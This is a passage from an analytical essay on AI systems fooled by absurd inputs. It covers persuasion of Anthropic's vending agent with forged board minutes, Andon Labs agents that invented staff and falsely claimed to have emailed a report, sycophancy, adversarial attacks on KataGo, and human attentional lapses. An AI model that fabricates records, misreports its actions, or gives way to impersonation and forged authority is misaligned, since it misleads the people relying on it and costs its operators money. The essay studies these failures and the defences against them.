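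After a week, Anthropic replaced this version with one that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had Seymour Cash as its chief executive. Seymour ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius rejected requests for lower prices. Long came back with a PDF that purported to show that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the paper's employees. Long had also forged the minutes of a board meeting, naming colleagues as board members. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's approval powers and all for-profit vending. Claudius passed this on to Seymour. After the two discussed it at some length, Seymour gave in and everything became free again.

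Only the Soviet story is clearly an absurd input. The fake rule and the forged minutes are ordinary lies, although Stern thought the minutes were obviously the work of an AI. The length of Long's first campaign also counts against a simple version of the view, because a chatbot that went along with any story would have given in long before 140 messages. Even so, the chatbot was easier to persuade than a human shopkeeper, who would still have refused after 1,000.

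Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have failed because its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, filled up. As messages pile up, the original instructions make up a smaller part of that text, and the model can more easily lose track of them. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that ran the experiment, added that this version of Claude had fewer built-in safeguards than the public versions. Long's tricks might therefore have worked less well on a public version.

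The timing fits the context-window explanation, because Claudius was strict while the channel was quiet. But opening the channel brought in more persuasion as well as more text, so the trial can't separate their effects. Researchers could do so by replaying Long's messages to two copies of the model and repeating the original instructions to only one of them every few turns. Andon Labs already runs models through a simulated vending business hundreds of times, as Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports, so repetition on this scale is practical.

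### Whether the agents knew better

This view holds that chatbots often recognise a premise as false and proceed anyway, which is a stronger claim than that they are easy to fool. An AI shopkeeper's messages can't establish whether it recognised a premise as false, but some models also write out their reasoning before they reply. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven vending machines in the offices of several companies, includes some of that reasoning.

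Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, asked an agent running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b who was responsible for keeping prices fair. The agent described a "Pricing and Finance Team" that did not exist. When Petersson asked for names, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it had none and should not fabricate real ones, then gave him four invented people with job titles. Another time, Petersson asked for the latest monthly safety inspection report, which did not exist. The agent wrote in its reasoning that it had no file and no way to send an email, but it still wrote a summary of the inspection, gave a made-up link and said it had emailed a copy.

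Both requests contained a false premise, though neither was silly, and in both cases the agent wrote down the relevant facts and then ignored them. This fits the view more closely than anything in the newsroom trial. But the evidence comes from only one small model, and the reasoning a model writes down may differ from what produces its answer.

A third incident is harder to interpret. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 launched a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, including special orders. A customer asked whether a Tesla Cybertruck was on the menu, and the agent said yes. Another customer bought $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, and the agent then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of that credit. Someone had earlier persuaded the agent to include a trust score and a business score for each customer in every message, and Andon Labs thought it was pursuing these scores more than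 profit.

Then someone asked whether the Happy Hour was financially viable. The agent calculated that the orders would cost about $493,345 to fill and had brought in $40, asked Andon Labs for guidance, and eventually cancelled orders. This supports the view, because the agent could evidently have done the calculation earlier. Andon Labs also concluded that the agent lacked general reasoning and intuition about what is reasonable. Both may be true, since an agent that can answer a question may still not consider it until someone asks.

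Andon Labs called all its agents "very sycophantic" and blamed this on their training for chat. It had used six language models, including some from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the trait was not limited to one company's models. It also found that reminding an agent of its profit goal helped offset a stream of exploitative requests. This finding fits both explanations, because a reminder restores a goal the agent may have lost track of, but it is also a new request, which a sycophantic agent would tend to follow.

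### Missing checks and short memories

Some of the tricks succeeded because the agent had no way to detect them. In another case from Andon Labs' report, customers copied an employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. The software showed the agent only the names of the people it was talking to, so it couldn't tell the employee from an impostor. A more suspicious agent might have questioned the price, but it still wouldn't have known who was asking. No laptops changed hands, because a person had to approve every purchase.

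The newsroom's Claudius was in a similar position with the forged minutes. Stern mentions no procedure for checking who sat on the board, whereas a human manager could have telephoned someone. Even Seymour's rule in Anthropic's office against selling at less than a 50 per cent margin was only an instruction from one chatbot to another. A hard limit, enforced by ordinary software outside the model, could have kept prices above zero whatever Claudius believed.

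Missing checks largely explain why these stories cost so much, but they explain less well why Claudius accepted them. Many human cashiers need a manager's approval for a large refund, but a cashier without that restriction would still not empty the shelves because a customer told him he was a Soviet machine. Both causes contributed to the Big Mihir episode, in which Claudius had no reliable way to count votes and believed the first person who reported the result.

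Andon Labs' larger businesses of 2026 suggest that memory matters too. According to Fortune (2026), each has a lead agent acting as chief executive and other agents handling purchasing, logistics and customer messages, while people do only the physical work. Mona, the lead agent at a café in Stockholm, runs on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026) reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that within about a month Mona had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and sold $5,700 worth of goods. It had ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, 6,000 napkins, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used.

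Nobody is reported to have tricked Mona into any of this. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thought Mona forgot what it had already bought because earlier orders had dropped out of its context window. The café was still losing money in November. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that it made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that running the model often cost at least as much as the day's revenue. An AI shop's losses are therefore not always evidence that the AI is gullible.

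An AI agent called Luna runs Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes it as handling hiring, stock and prices while human attendants greet customers. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that Luna had dismissed an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote and had to be reminded of it before the dismissal. This resembles Mona's forgetting. An agent that always tried to be nice would probably not have dismissed the employee, although whoever reminded Luna of the policy may have prompted the decision.

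Luna also bargains, but it evidently doesn't accept every proposal. RetailWire, citing NBC News, reports that a customer offered to make a YouTube video about the shop in return for a discount, and Luna agreed to give them a free sweatshirt. When an NBC reporter made a similar offer for a candle, Luna declined. A human manager might have made the same decisions, since publicity can be worth the price of a sweatshirt. Two exchanges are too few to show that agents have become harder to persuade.

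### What playing along is good for

Chatbots would be worse if they never went along with a made-up premise. Someone who asks for a short story narrated by a Soviet vending machine wants the model to accept that the machine can narrate. Language learners ask chatbots to play waiters, and lawyers ask them to argue from facts that nobody has established. Even the explanation of the badger proverb would have been a good answer if the user had asked what such a saying might mean.

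Going along with a story becomes a problem when the agent also controls something outside the conversation. In the newsroom, Claudius used the same stream of text to join in the joke and to run the shop, so the "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All" affected real snacks. The security company LayerX found the same weakness in six AI agents that operate web browsers, which handed over login details when given a rigged puzzle game.

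One possible fix is therefore to let a model accept any premise in what it writes, but require evidence before it changes a price, spends money or reveals a password. Anthropic's rule that Claudius must research a product before quoting a price was a modest version of this, and it did not restrict how friendly Claudius could be when discussing tungsten cubes.

Training agents to distrust anything odd would be a cruder fix, and it would cause errors of its own. During the first phase of Project Vend, Claudius referred to a conversation with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee of the company correctly said that no such person existed, Claudius distrusted the correction, replied indignantly and threatened to find another restocking service. The onion contract could have gone wrong in the same way, because a 1958 law against trading onion futures sounds made up. Seymour Cash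 avoided an illegal deal because it believed the person who mentioned the law.

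## The view that a fixed system loses to an opponent who keeps searching

Katherine Long needed more than 140 messages to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine. On this view, the number of attempts matters more than the story she told. The silliness is incidental, because an opponent who found a serious trick first would use that instead.

An opponent who keeps trying new ideas can beat a fixed system even if each idea is very unlikely to work. Suppose, for illustration, that each idea has a one in a thousand chance of success, independently of the others. Someone who tries 3,000 ideas then has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. If the system doesn't learn from the defeat, the same idea can keep working.

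### Why a frozen opponent is easier to beat

When two people play each other repeatedly, both adjust. A poker player whose bluffs keep working will bluff more often, until the other player starts to call them. Many AI systems do not adjust this way, because their developers train them, freeze them and release them. Researchers call the system under attack the victim. A frozen victim's habits stay the same, so the adversary only has to search for a way to beat them.

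In symbols, let $u(\pi,\nu)$ be the average result for a player who uses strategy $\pi$ against an opponent who uses strategy $\nu$, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. If the opponent can adapt, the most a player can guarantee is

$$v^*=\max_{\pi}\min_{\nu}u(\pi,\nu)$$

The minimum represents an opponent who always responds as well as possible. Against a victim with the fixed strategy $\nu_0$, the minimum disappears and only a search for the best $\pi$ remains. The victim's exploitability is the difference between the best result of that search and what the player could have guaranteed anyway:

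$$\text{exploitability}(\nu_0)=\max_{\pi}u(\pi,\nu_0)-v^*$$

In rock-paper-scissors, $v^*$ is 0. Suppose a program plays rock 40 per cent of the time, and paper and scissors 30 per cent each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40 per cent of the rounds and loses 30, so the program's exploitability is 0.1. But always playing paper is a bad strategy in general, because anyone who notices will play scissors and win every round.

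Rock-paper-scissors is also the standard example of non-transitivity, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. In a non-transitive game, the champion may lose to someone who loses to everybody else. This can't happen in a transitive game, because anyone who beats the champion also beats everyone the champion beats.

Many game-playing programs learn by playing against copies of themselves. This should make them harder to exploit, because they can learn from defeats that expose their weaknesses. Idealised versions of this process provably reach a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training stops far short of that in a game as large as Go, which has about $10^{172}$ possible positions. Nobody can compute exactly how exploitable a Go program is. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) proposed training a second program to beat the first and using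 its results as an estimate. The estimate is a lower bound, because a better attacker might do better.

### Training an opponent for KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a group with no empty point next to it is captured. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends after two passes in a row.

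KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. KataGo can also search through possible continuations before it moves, and programmers measure this search in "visits" per move. The team estimated that KataGo without search plays about as well as a top-100 European player, and that it plays better than any human when it uses more than 128 visits.

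The team's program could only place stones or pass, like any other player. But during training it could check how a copy of KataGo's network would respond to any position. Such training produces an adversarial policy, a way of behaving that beats a particular victim by exploiting its weaknesses rather than by playing well. Some members of the team had developed the idea in 2019 with simulated wrestlers and runners.

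The attacking network started with no knowledge of Go and played game after game against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacking network learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

When a normal Go program searches ahead, it predicts its opponent's replies by working out what it would play in the opponent's place, which makes sense when it is playing a copy of itself. The adversary instead used KataGo's network at every point in the search where it would be KataGo's turn. It could therefore make plans that relied on blunders a good player would never expect.

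A complete beginner loses almost every game against a champion and learns little from the results. The team therefore first trained the adversary against older, weaker versions of KataGo, and moved on to a stronger version each time the adversary was winning more than half its games. For the second attack described below, they then gradually increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

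### Passing too early

The first adversary to succeed took one corner of the board and left some stones scattered around the large area that KataGo controlled. In a game between people, the adversary would lose, because the players would agree that the scattered stones were as good as captured, remove them, and count the area for KataGo. The rules used for computer play have no such step, and an empty area that touches stones of both colours counts for neither player. KataGo needed to capture the stray stones before the game ended, but it passed. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and won with the points from its corner.

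The adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo without search, and training it took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

Some Go players objected that KataGo had behaved like a polite human who considers the game over. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off the features that cause this behaviour, and that KataGo had trained under variants of the same rules. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent after its last move, but it won only three. A better objection is that the trick depends on KataGo not looking ahead. The trick stopped working when KataGo used 32 visits per move, which is very little search.

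The team also wrote a cruder program that placed stones at random. It won every game against an older version of KataGo playing without search, but that version became much harder to beat once it had four search visits per move.

The team then patched KataGo with a few lines of ordinary code that forbade it to pass while passing could still change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. But the patch created a new weakness. Go has standoffs in which whoever moves first loses stones, so the right move is to pass. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs, which the original KataGo could handle, and consistently beat the patched version.

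### Losing a ring of stones

When the team repeated the main attack on the patched KataGo, the adversary found a different weakness. It got KataGo to connect its stones in a large ring, then surrounded the ring and captured it.

| Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing trick | No search | 1,048 | 99.9% |
| Passing trick, after the patch | No search | 1,000 | 0% |
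| Ring trick, after the patch | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Ring trick, after the patch | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Ring trick, without the patch | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Ring trick, without the patch | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two rates come from only 50 games each, so the true rate at ten million visits could plausibly be anywhere from just under 60 to just over 80 per cent. Even so, a human champion would be very unlikely to win a single game at that setting, which takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware.

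A Go expert on the team analysed one game. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90 per cent before the tenth move. At move 20 the adversary began a small square of stones that looked doomed, and KataGo's stones closed around it in a ring. From move 74 the adversary slowly surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move at any time until move 189, and the expert thought that a person who had been playing for a few months might have found one. In games like this, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often did not reflect the danger until one move before the capture.

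David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network overcounts the empty points around a ring of stones. To judge whether a group is safe, it has to count the empty points the group touches, which it does by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information may travel all the way round and count the same points again, which would make the group look far safer than it is. The team tested part of this by changing a stone or two, which broke the ring but left the position otherwise practically the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. This is good evidence that the ring causes the error, but the double counting remains a hypothesis.

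The history of the adversary's training supports the claim that silliness is a by-product, since nothing in the training rewarded odd play. Early on, the expert could find no consistent strategy in the adversary's games. About 40 per cent of the way through training, the adversary was winning by trapping large groups that mostly weren't rings. It settled on rings later, and once it faced opponents with more search, it began to set traps that took more moves to complete. KataGo's decisive mistake came on average 8.4 moves before the capture when it used ten million visits, compared with 6.4 moves when it used far less search.

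More search helps KataGo. Given 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of ten positions where it had blundered with 1,600. But in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move every time, even with a billion visits per position.

### Losing to beginners

The ring adversary beats KataGo, which beats the best professionals, but amateurs can beat the adversary because it plays Go at the level of a novice. The team let the public play it on an online Go server for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. A team member who was new to Go also beat it.

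This matters because training a new program to beat KataGo could have produced just a better Go player, without revealing any hidden weakness in KataGo. It also counts against an earlier theory that games like Go become more transitive as players improve. If that were true of KataGo, a novice should have had no chance against it.

The passing adversary's skill was specific to its victim. It beat the newest KataGo almost every time, but by the end of training its win rate against an older, weaker version had fallen to about 22 per cent. A victim that keeps changing should therefore be harder to beat, and KataGo's own development is a test of this. In December 2022, Wu began including ring positions in about 0.08 per cent of KataGo's training games. By May 2023, the original ring adversary could not win any of 400 games against a new version that used search.

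The team then resumed the adversary's training against the newer versions, and it reached a 47 per cent win rate at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings. The retraining had stopped one particular attacker, but not one that could keep searching. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that later rounds of retraining failed in the same way, as many defences for chat models have. The retraining did make the attack require much more computation, and Wang and colleagues think that far more retraining might make KataGo impractical to exploit.

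### A parade of monsters and an invisible team

People can search too, though far more slowly. Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five each try to destroy a building in the other's base. In 2017, OpenAI built a program that beat several top professionals at a one-against-one version, including Sumail, who lost 6–0 and called it unbeatable. OpenAI then let people at a tournament try to beat it by any means. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), they played more than 1,000 games and found three kinds of trick that worked.

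The funniest trick used creeps, the computer-controlled soldiers that march out from each side's base. Each time new enemy creeps appeared, the player provoked them into chasing him. Dozens ended up following him around the map, and the program eventually lost its defensive tower because they weren't there to protect it. Another trick was to buy two items that made the player faster than the program from the start, which allowed a quick kill. In the third, which required only skill, strong players landed several difficult attacks in the opening moments.

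This record fits the view that silliness is incidental. Only the parade looks absurd, and another absurd idea failed when a player tried to distract the program with a rush by his courier, the creature that delivers his purchases.

OpenAI Five, the program for the full five-against-five game, had weaknesses too. In an exhibition in August 2018, it won two games against a team of very strong players but lost the third after the audience picked bad characters for it (OpenAI, 2018). In the second game, a human player put a wall of rock in front of one of its characters, and the character stood still instead of looking for a way out. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* adds that the program dealt poorly with invisible opponents, a weakness OpenAI already knew about.

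By April 2019, OpenAI Five could beat the world champions 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days in an event called the Arena. OpenAI (2019) said it wanted to find out how exploitable the program was. Shortly before the Arena opened, Irpan (2019) predicted in a blog post that somebody would find a "cheese" strategy (gamers' slang for a low-effort trick), because the number of people trying would matter more than their skill.

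*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4 per cent, and lost to only 29 of 3,193 teams. The win rate is slightly inflated because 3,140 of the wins came from human teams that gave up, some before play began. Without those games, OpenAI Five lost about 1 per cent. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that ten of the 42 losses were to the same team.

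That team had found a trick it could repeat. According to ONE Esports, the players refused to take part in team fights, attacked buildings in one part of the map and then escaped using invisibility. They also intercepted the program's creeps before the creeps could reach their base, which made their own buildings much harder to destroy. The program was slow to defend its main building once they had exposed it. The strategy is more odd than silly, although winning a fighting game by hiding might look funny to an onlooker. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* notes that the program was not learning during the event, so a trick that worked once could work again.

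The Arena is weaker evidence for the view than the Go experiments are. Most of the winners were excellent players, not ordinary people with a silly trick. GamesBeat reports that the 115 players who took part in a win had an average rating of 6,500, whereas 58 per cent of players were below 3,000 in OpenAI's figures from 2017. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, said that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that defeats ordinary scripted programs, according to PCGamesInsider.biz's *Over 99 per cent of players couldn’t beat OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot*.

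The public, however, had little time to search. Teams averaged just over two games each, while the ring adversary played about a million games in training. A longer event might have produced many more repeatable tricks, or players might have run out of ideas.

### One win against AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a war game in which players build up an economy and an army. DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, each by 5–0, in test matches that DeepMind made public in January 2019. MaNa then played one more game, live, and won. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* attributes the win to "a blatant failure of the AI to manage its units sensibly", which MaNa noticed and exploited. Some viewers thought that a flying troop transport had disrupted the program's plan.

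AlphaStar's ten wins over the professionals are weaker evidence of robustness than they look, because "AlphaStar" was a collection of programs. DeepMind used a different one in each game, so a weakness that a player noticed in one game might be absent from the next. Fortune (2019) quotes a message in which TLO defended MaNa's play and said how hard it was to face an opponent like AlphaStar with no previous experience of it. The professionals never had the repeated attempts against the same opponent that an attacker needs, according to this view.

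MaNa's win is also hard to interpret, because a single game can't show whether he won through a clever trick or because he faced a weaker version of AlphaStar. In the live game, AlphaStar had to move a camera around the map as people do, while in the earlier games it received information about the whole visible map at once. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the camera version was a prototype with only seven days of training, though the company's internal ratings put it almost level with the other version.

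DeepMind had taken the danger seriously from the start. It noted that professionals had easily beaten earlier StarCraft programs by finding "inventive ways to provoke" mistakes. It also compared the game to rock-paper-scissors because no single strategy is best. AlphaStar therefore trained in a league of many programs with different goals. DeepMind (2019) described some of these programs as exploiters, whose job was to expose the main program's flaws rather than to beat everyone. In effect, the main program faced opponents that kept searching for its weaknesses during training, before any human could do so.

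### What an attacker needs

An obvious objection is that the attack on KataGo required advantages that most attackers lack. The team could consult a copy of KataGo's network as often as it liked. Training the ring adversary also took 14 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo, or about six years on a single V100, a graphics chip common in AI training. An earlier version trained with about half as much won 94 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, but even that much computing power is far more than a prankster would use.

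The effort of finding a trick matters less if other attackers can reuse it. The team tried the ring adversary, without further training, on two other superhuman Go programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary was still predicting its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo, and the best human players almost never beat either program.

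People were much better at transferring the trick to other programs. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to build and capture rings without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the Go server, a program set up by someone unconnected to the team. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the trick against several top programs, including ELF OpenGo and the Chinese program FineArt.

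The access and computing power seem to have been important for discovering the weakness, but were needed much less for exploiting it. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals practised with it, but as far as the team knows, nobody had used either trick against it before. Pelrine was also an expert, and a beginner would probably struggle to surround a large ring while holding enough of the rest of the board. Typing a joke to a chatbot takes no such skill, so attackers without computer assistance may get further with chatbots than in Go.

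A different objection is that Go programs may be unusually fragile, and Wang and colleagues accept that this is possible. They report another successful attack, in which an opponent trained by Timbers and colleagues won 65 per cent of its games against a version of AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, at 800 visits per move. But that result does little to answer the objection, because AlphaZero was also playing Go and had learned it in much the same way as KataGo.

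The view is also false in theory if it is meant to cover every fixed system. A program that chooses rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability never changes its strategy, yet no opponent can beat it in the long run. Systems that play less than perfectly have weaknesses, but these may be small. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) measured such weaknesses in a small three-player version of Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. Opponents trained to exploit a program called Solly gained about 1 unit per round when Solly had trained for only 10,000 steps, and about 0.25 when it had trained much longer. The opponents were very small networks, so a more powerful search might have gained more.

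## The view that these cases prove less than they seem to

Sceptics think the well-known cases distort the subject because they are a biased sample. The Marines under the cardboard box became famous because the story is funny, while few people will ever hear about a program that loses a quarter of a unit per round at Liar's Poker, though that is a weakness too. Sceptics also think that many of the well-known cases come from tests whose organisers were hoping for failures, and that the people retelling them assume too readily that a human would have done better.

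### The pranks nobody posts

Someone who fools a robotaxi has a video worth sharing, while someone whose trick fails has a video of a car driving past. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a share $p$ of attempts succeed, and that people publish a share $a$ of the successes and a share $b$ of the failures. The proportion of published attempts that show a success is then

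$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

If a trick works once in 100 attempts, and people publish half of the successes but only one in 1,000 of the failures, about 83 per cent of the published attempts will be successes.

Many of the famous cases come without a count of attempts, so they don't show how often the trick works. Nobody knows how many other children drew on moustaches that fooled no age check, or how many game characters failed the face scan that Sam Bridges passed. Where organisers did count, the system sometimes looks much better. OpenAI Five lost fewer than one in 100 of its public games, though a news story about the team that kept beating it gives a very different impression.

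Complete counts don't always support the sceptic, though. The team that attacked KataGo counted every game in its test matches, and its ring adversary won most of them. The studies of odd poses and altered pictures also scored every picture. Selective reporting can make a rare failure look common, but one well-documented failure still proves that a weakness exists. The objection is therefore much stronger against claims about how often absurd inputs work than against the claim that they can work at all.

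### Invited attackers

Sceptics also object to the conditions of these cases, since many of the attackers were invited and the systems were often not at full strength. The newsroom's Claudius had fewer safeguards than public versions of Claude, DARPA's robot was an early prototype, and KataGo lost to the passing trick only when it used little or no look-ahead.

The damage was usually small and quickly undone. Lifting a cone off the bonnet freed a robotaxi, and a few lines of code stopped KataGo from passing too early. A sceptic can read these cases as ordinary product development, in which testers find faults and engineers fix them, and think they stand out only because they make good stories.

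This reply is fair to anyone who uses the newsroom trial to predict what an AI shopkeeper would lose in a real business, but weaker for someone who wants to know how the model behaves. Removing the outer protections shows what the model does on its own, which a company needs to know before deciding which protections to add. Some of the attackers were also uninvited. Safe Street Rebel and Jason Carr stopped robotaxis that were operating on public roads, and British users got past age checks that were already in service.

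### What people fail to notice

Calling an input absurd involves guessing what would fool a person, and sceptics doubt that onlookers guess well. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of what humans can do.

The best-known evidence comes from Simons and Chabris's *Gorillas in our midst* (1999). They showed people a 75-second video of two teams, each passing a basketball, and asked them to count one team's passes. Partway through, a woman with an open umbrella or a woman in a gorilla suit walked through the players and was in view for five seconds. Of 192 viewers, 46 per cent noticed nothing unusual.

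How often viewers noticed the intruder depended heavily on the details. In half of the videos the figures were partly transparent, as in similar older experiments, and only 42 per cent of viewers noticed the intruder, compared with 67 per cent when everyone was solid. Viewers noticed the gorilla less often than the umbrella (44 against 65 per cent). The gorilla was black, and people watching the black team noticed it about twice as often as people watching the white team. Six of twelve viewers missed the gorilla in a further version where it stopped among the players, faced the camera and thumped its chest.

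Simons and Chabris also describe an earlier experiment even closer to an absurd input. An experimenter asked someone for directions, and while a door passed between them, a different person took the experimenter's place. The people giving directions often carried on without noticing. Few would expect this to work. Likewise, 90 per cent of people predict they would notice the gorilla, according to Live Science's *'Invisible Gorilla' Test Shows How Little We Notice*.

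These results weaken the claim that no human would miss something so obvious, but they don't quite match the case of the robot in the traffic circle. In an older version of the experiment, people who weren't counting anything always noticed the umbrella woman. The robot had no passes to count, so the fair human equivalent is a sentry busy with something else. Real sentries often are, and even trained people miss things when they are busy. Some pilots landing in a flight simulator, with flight data projected on the windscreen, failed to notice another plane blocking their path.

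The causes probably also differ. The viewers knew what a gorilla looks like and would have recognised it if they had been paying attention to it, while the usual explanation for the robot's failure is that it had never learned what a somersaulting person looks like. People who miss the gorilla may even have some awareness of it. Young (2024), in *Did you perceive the invisible gorilla after all?*, describes newer evidence of some awareness in people who did not knowingly see the object.

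### Three hundred pennies

Odd remarks can also make people more compliant. Davis and Knowles (1999), in *A disrupt-then-reframe technique of social influence*, tested this by selling note cards door to door for a local charity. The seller disrupted the pitch by giving the price as 300 pennies, then reframed it by explaining that this was $3 and adding, "It's a bargain." Kardes, Fennis and colleagues (2007), in *The Role of the Need for Cognitive Closure*, report that across four experiments, 65 to 90 per cent of people who heard both parts complied, compared with 25 to 50 per cent of those who heard only the disruption or only the reframing.

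Kardes and colleagues tested the trick in a European supermarket, where sales staff offered 147 shoppers a box of Christmas sweets for one euro. When the staff first gave the price as "100 Eurocents" and paused for two seconds, 65 per cent bought a box, compared with 44 per cent when the staff just said one euro. On a Dutch campus, the same trick raised the share of students who paid three euros to join a fictitious interest group from 13 to 30 per cent.

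The students had also filled in a questionnaire about how much they disliked uncertainty. Among those who disliked it most, the odd price raised sign-ups from 17 to 43 per cent. Among the rest, sign-ups rose from 9 to 16 per cent, which could be chance. Kardes and colleagues infer that the strange price briefly confuses people, and that those who find confusion unpleasant accept the next clear statement they hear.

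The remark may not need to be confusing. The psychologist Dolinski describes an experiment in which incense sellers first asked passers-by whether men or women were more sensitive to smell. About one in five then bought some, compared with one in 17 when the sellers went straight into their pitch. Dolinski thinks the conversation itself made the difference, because people treat someone they have talked with less like a stranger. In a related experiment, some students were drawn into conversation before being asked for a donation, in several cases by a question about what they studied. Of these students, 31 per cent gave money, compared with 11 per cent of those who heard only a monologue.

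So a person's resistance can drop for reasons that have nothing to do with the merits of the request. This supports the sceptic, particularly as Claudius also gave in after long conversations. But the requests in these experiments were reasonable. The sweets cost one euro either way, and shoppers who bought them got what they paid for. Nobody persuaded a cashier to give away the stock. The experiments show that nonsense can sway someone who is undecided about a small purchase, which is a much smaller effect than convincing a shopkeeper that he is a Soviet vending machine.

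### Images made to fool machines

People also show some agreement with image classifiers that mislabel meaningless pictures. A program can generate an abstract pattern that a classifier confidently labels "bagel". Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people 48 such patterns, each with the classifier's label and one picked at random from the other patterns' labels. Asked which label the machine had chosen, people were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. In another version, Zhou and Firestone asked only "What is this?" and let people choose from all 48 labels. Nine in ten people still agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

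Another team disputed how much this means. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that the agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and between images. Participants seemed to be making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. For example, someone might pick "bagel" over "pinwheel" for an orange-yellow blob because it looks more like a bagel, without actually seeing a bagel. When the researchers controlled for the choice of images and the available answers, agreement fell to near chance.

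The better evidence concerns subtle pixel changes that make a classifier mistake one object for another. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which people saw two nearly identical copies of a photograph and were asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. In some trials the photograph did not show a cat, but the researchers had altered one copy to push neural networks towards that answer. People could look for as long as they liked, and they favoured the altered copy about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance across three experiments with nearly 400 people each.

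This is good evidence that people are sensitive to some of the same patterns as the networks, but not that they are as easy to fool. The same kind of change can make a network call an elephant a clock, while a person still sees an elephant and shows only a slight preference when forced to choose between two almost identical pictures of it.

### Equal conditions

Chaz Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, turned such findings into a general argument about how to compare people with machines. His 2020 paper, *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes what a system knows (its competence) from what it does in a particular test (its performance). Babies drop their toys, but they stare longer at an object that floats unsupported than at one resting on a surface. This suggests that they expect things to fall and drop toys because they have poor control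 of their hands. A test that didn't allow for their clumsiness would underestimate what they know about gravity.

Firestone proposes several ways to compare people and machines fairly. One is to give the machine human limits. When researchers made networks view images through a model of the human retina, the changes needed to make the networks classify a cat as a dog became visible, and people who glimpsed the altered pictures saw dogs too. Another is to give people the machine's limits, as Zhou and Firestone did by restricting the labels people could choose. A classifier can't label an image "some wavy lines", so "bagel" may be the best label available.

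Sometimes people and networks need to be tested on different materials. One team found that people's ability to recognise an object from a small patch of a picture drops sharply once the patch gets too small, while a network's declines gradually. The team had chosen patches that suited people. When other researchers chose patches that suited the network, its accuracy dropped just as sharply.

A difference that survives such adjustments is more likely to be real. Firestone's example is judging whether two shapes are the same, which people find trivial. Nine image networks did little better than guessing. Even this difference may not be deep. The researchers who tested the networks attributed the failure to their one-way design, which has no feedback from later stages to earlier ones. But Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) argue in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in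 humans and machines*, based on their own visual reasoning tests, that feedback may not be necessary.

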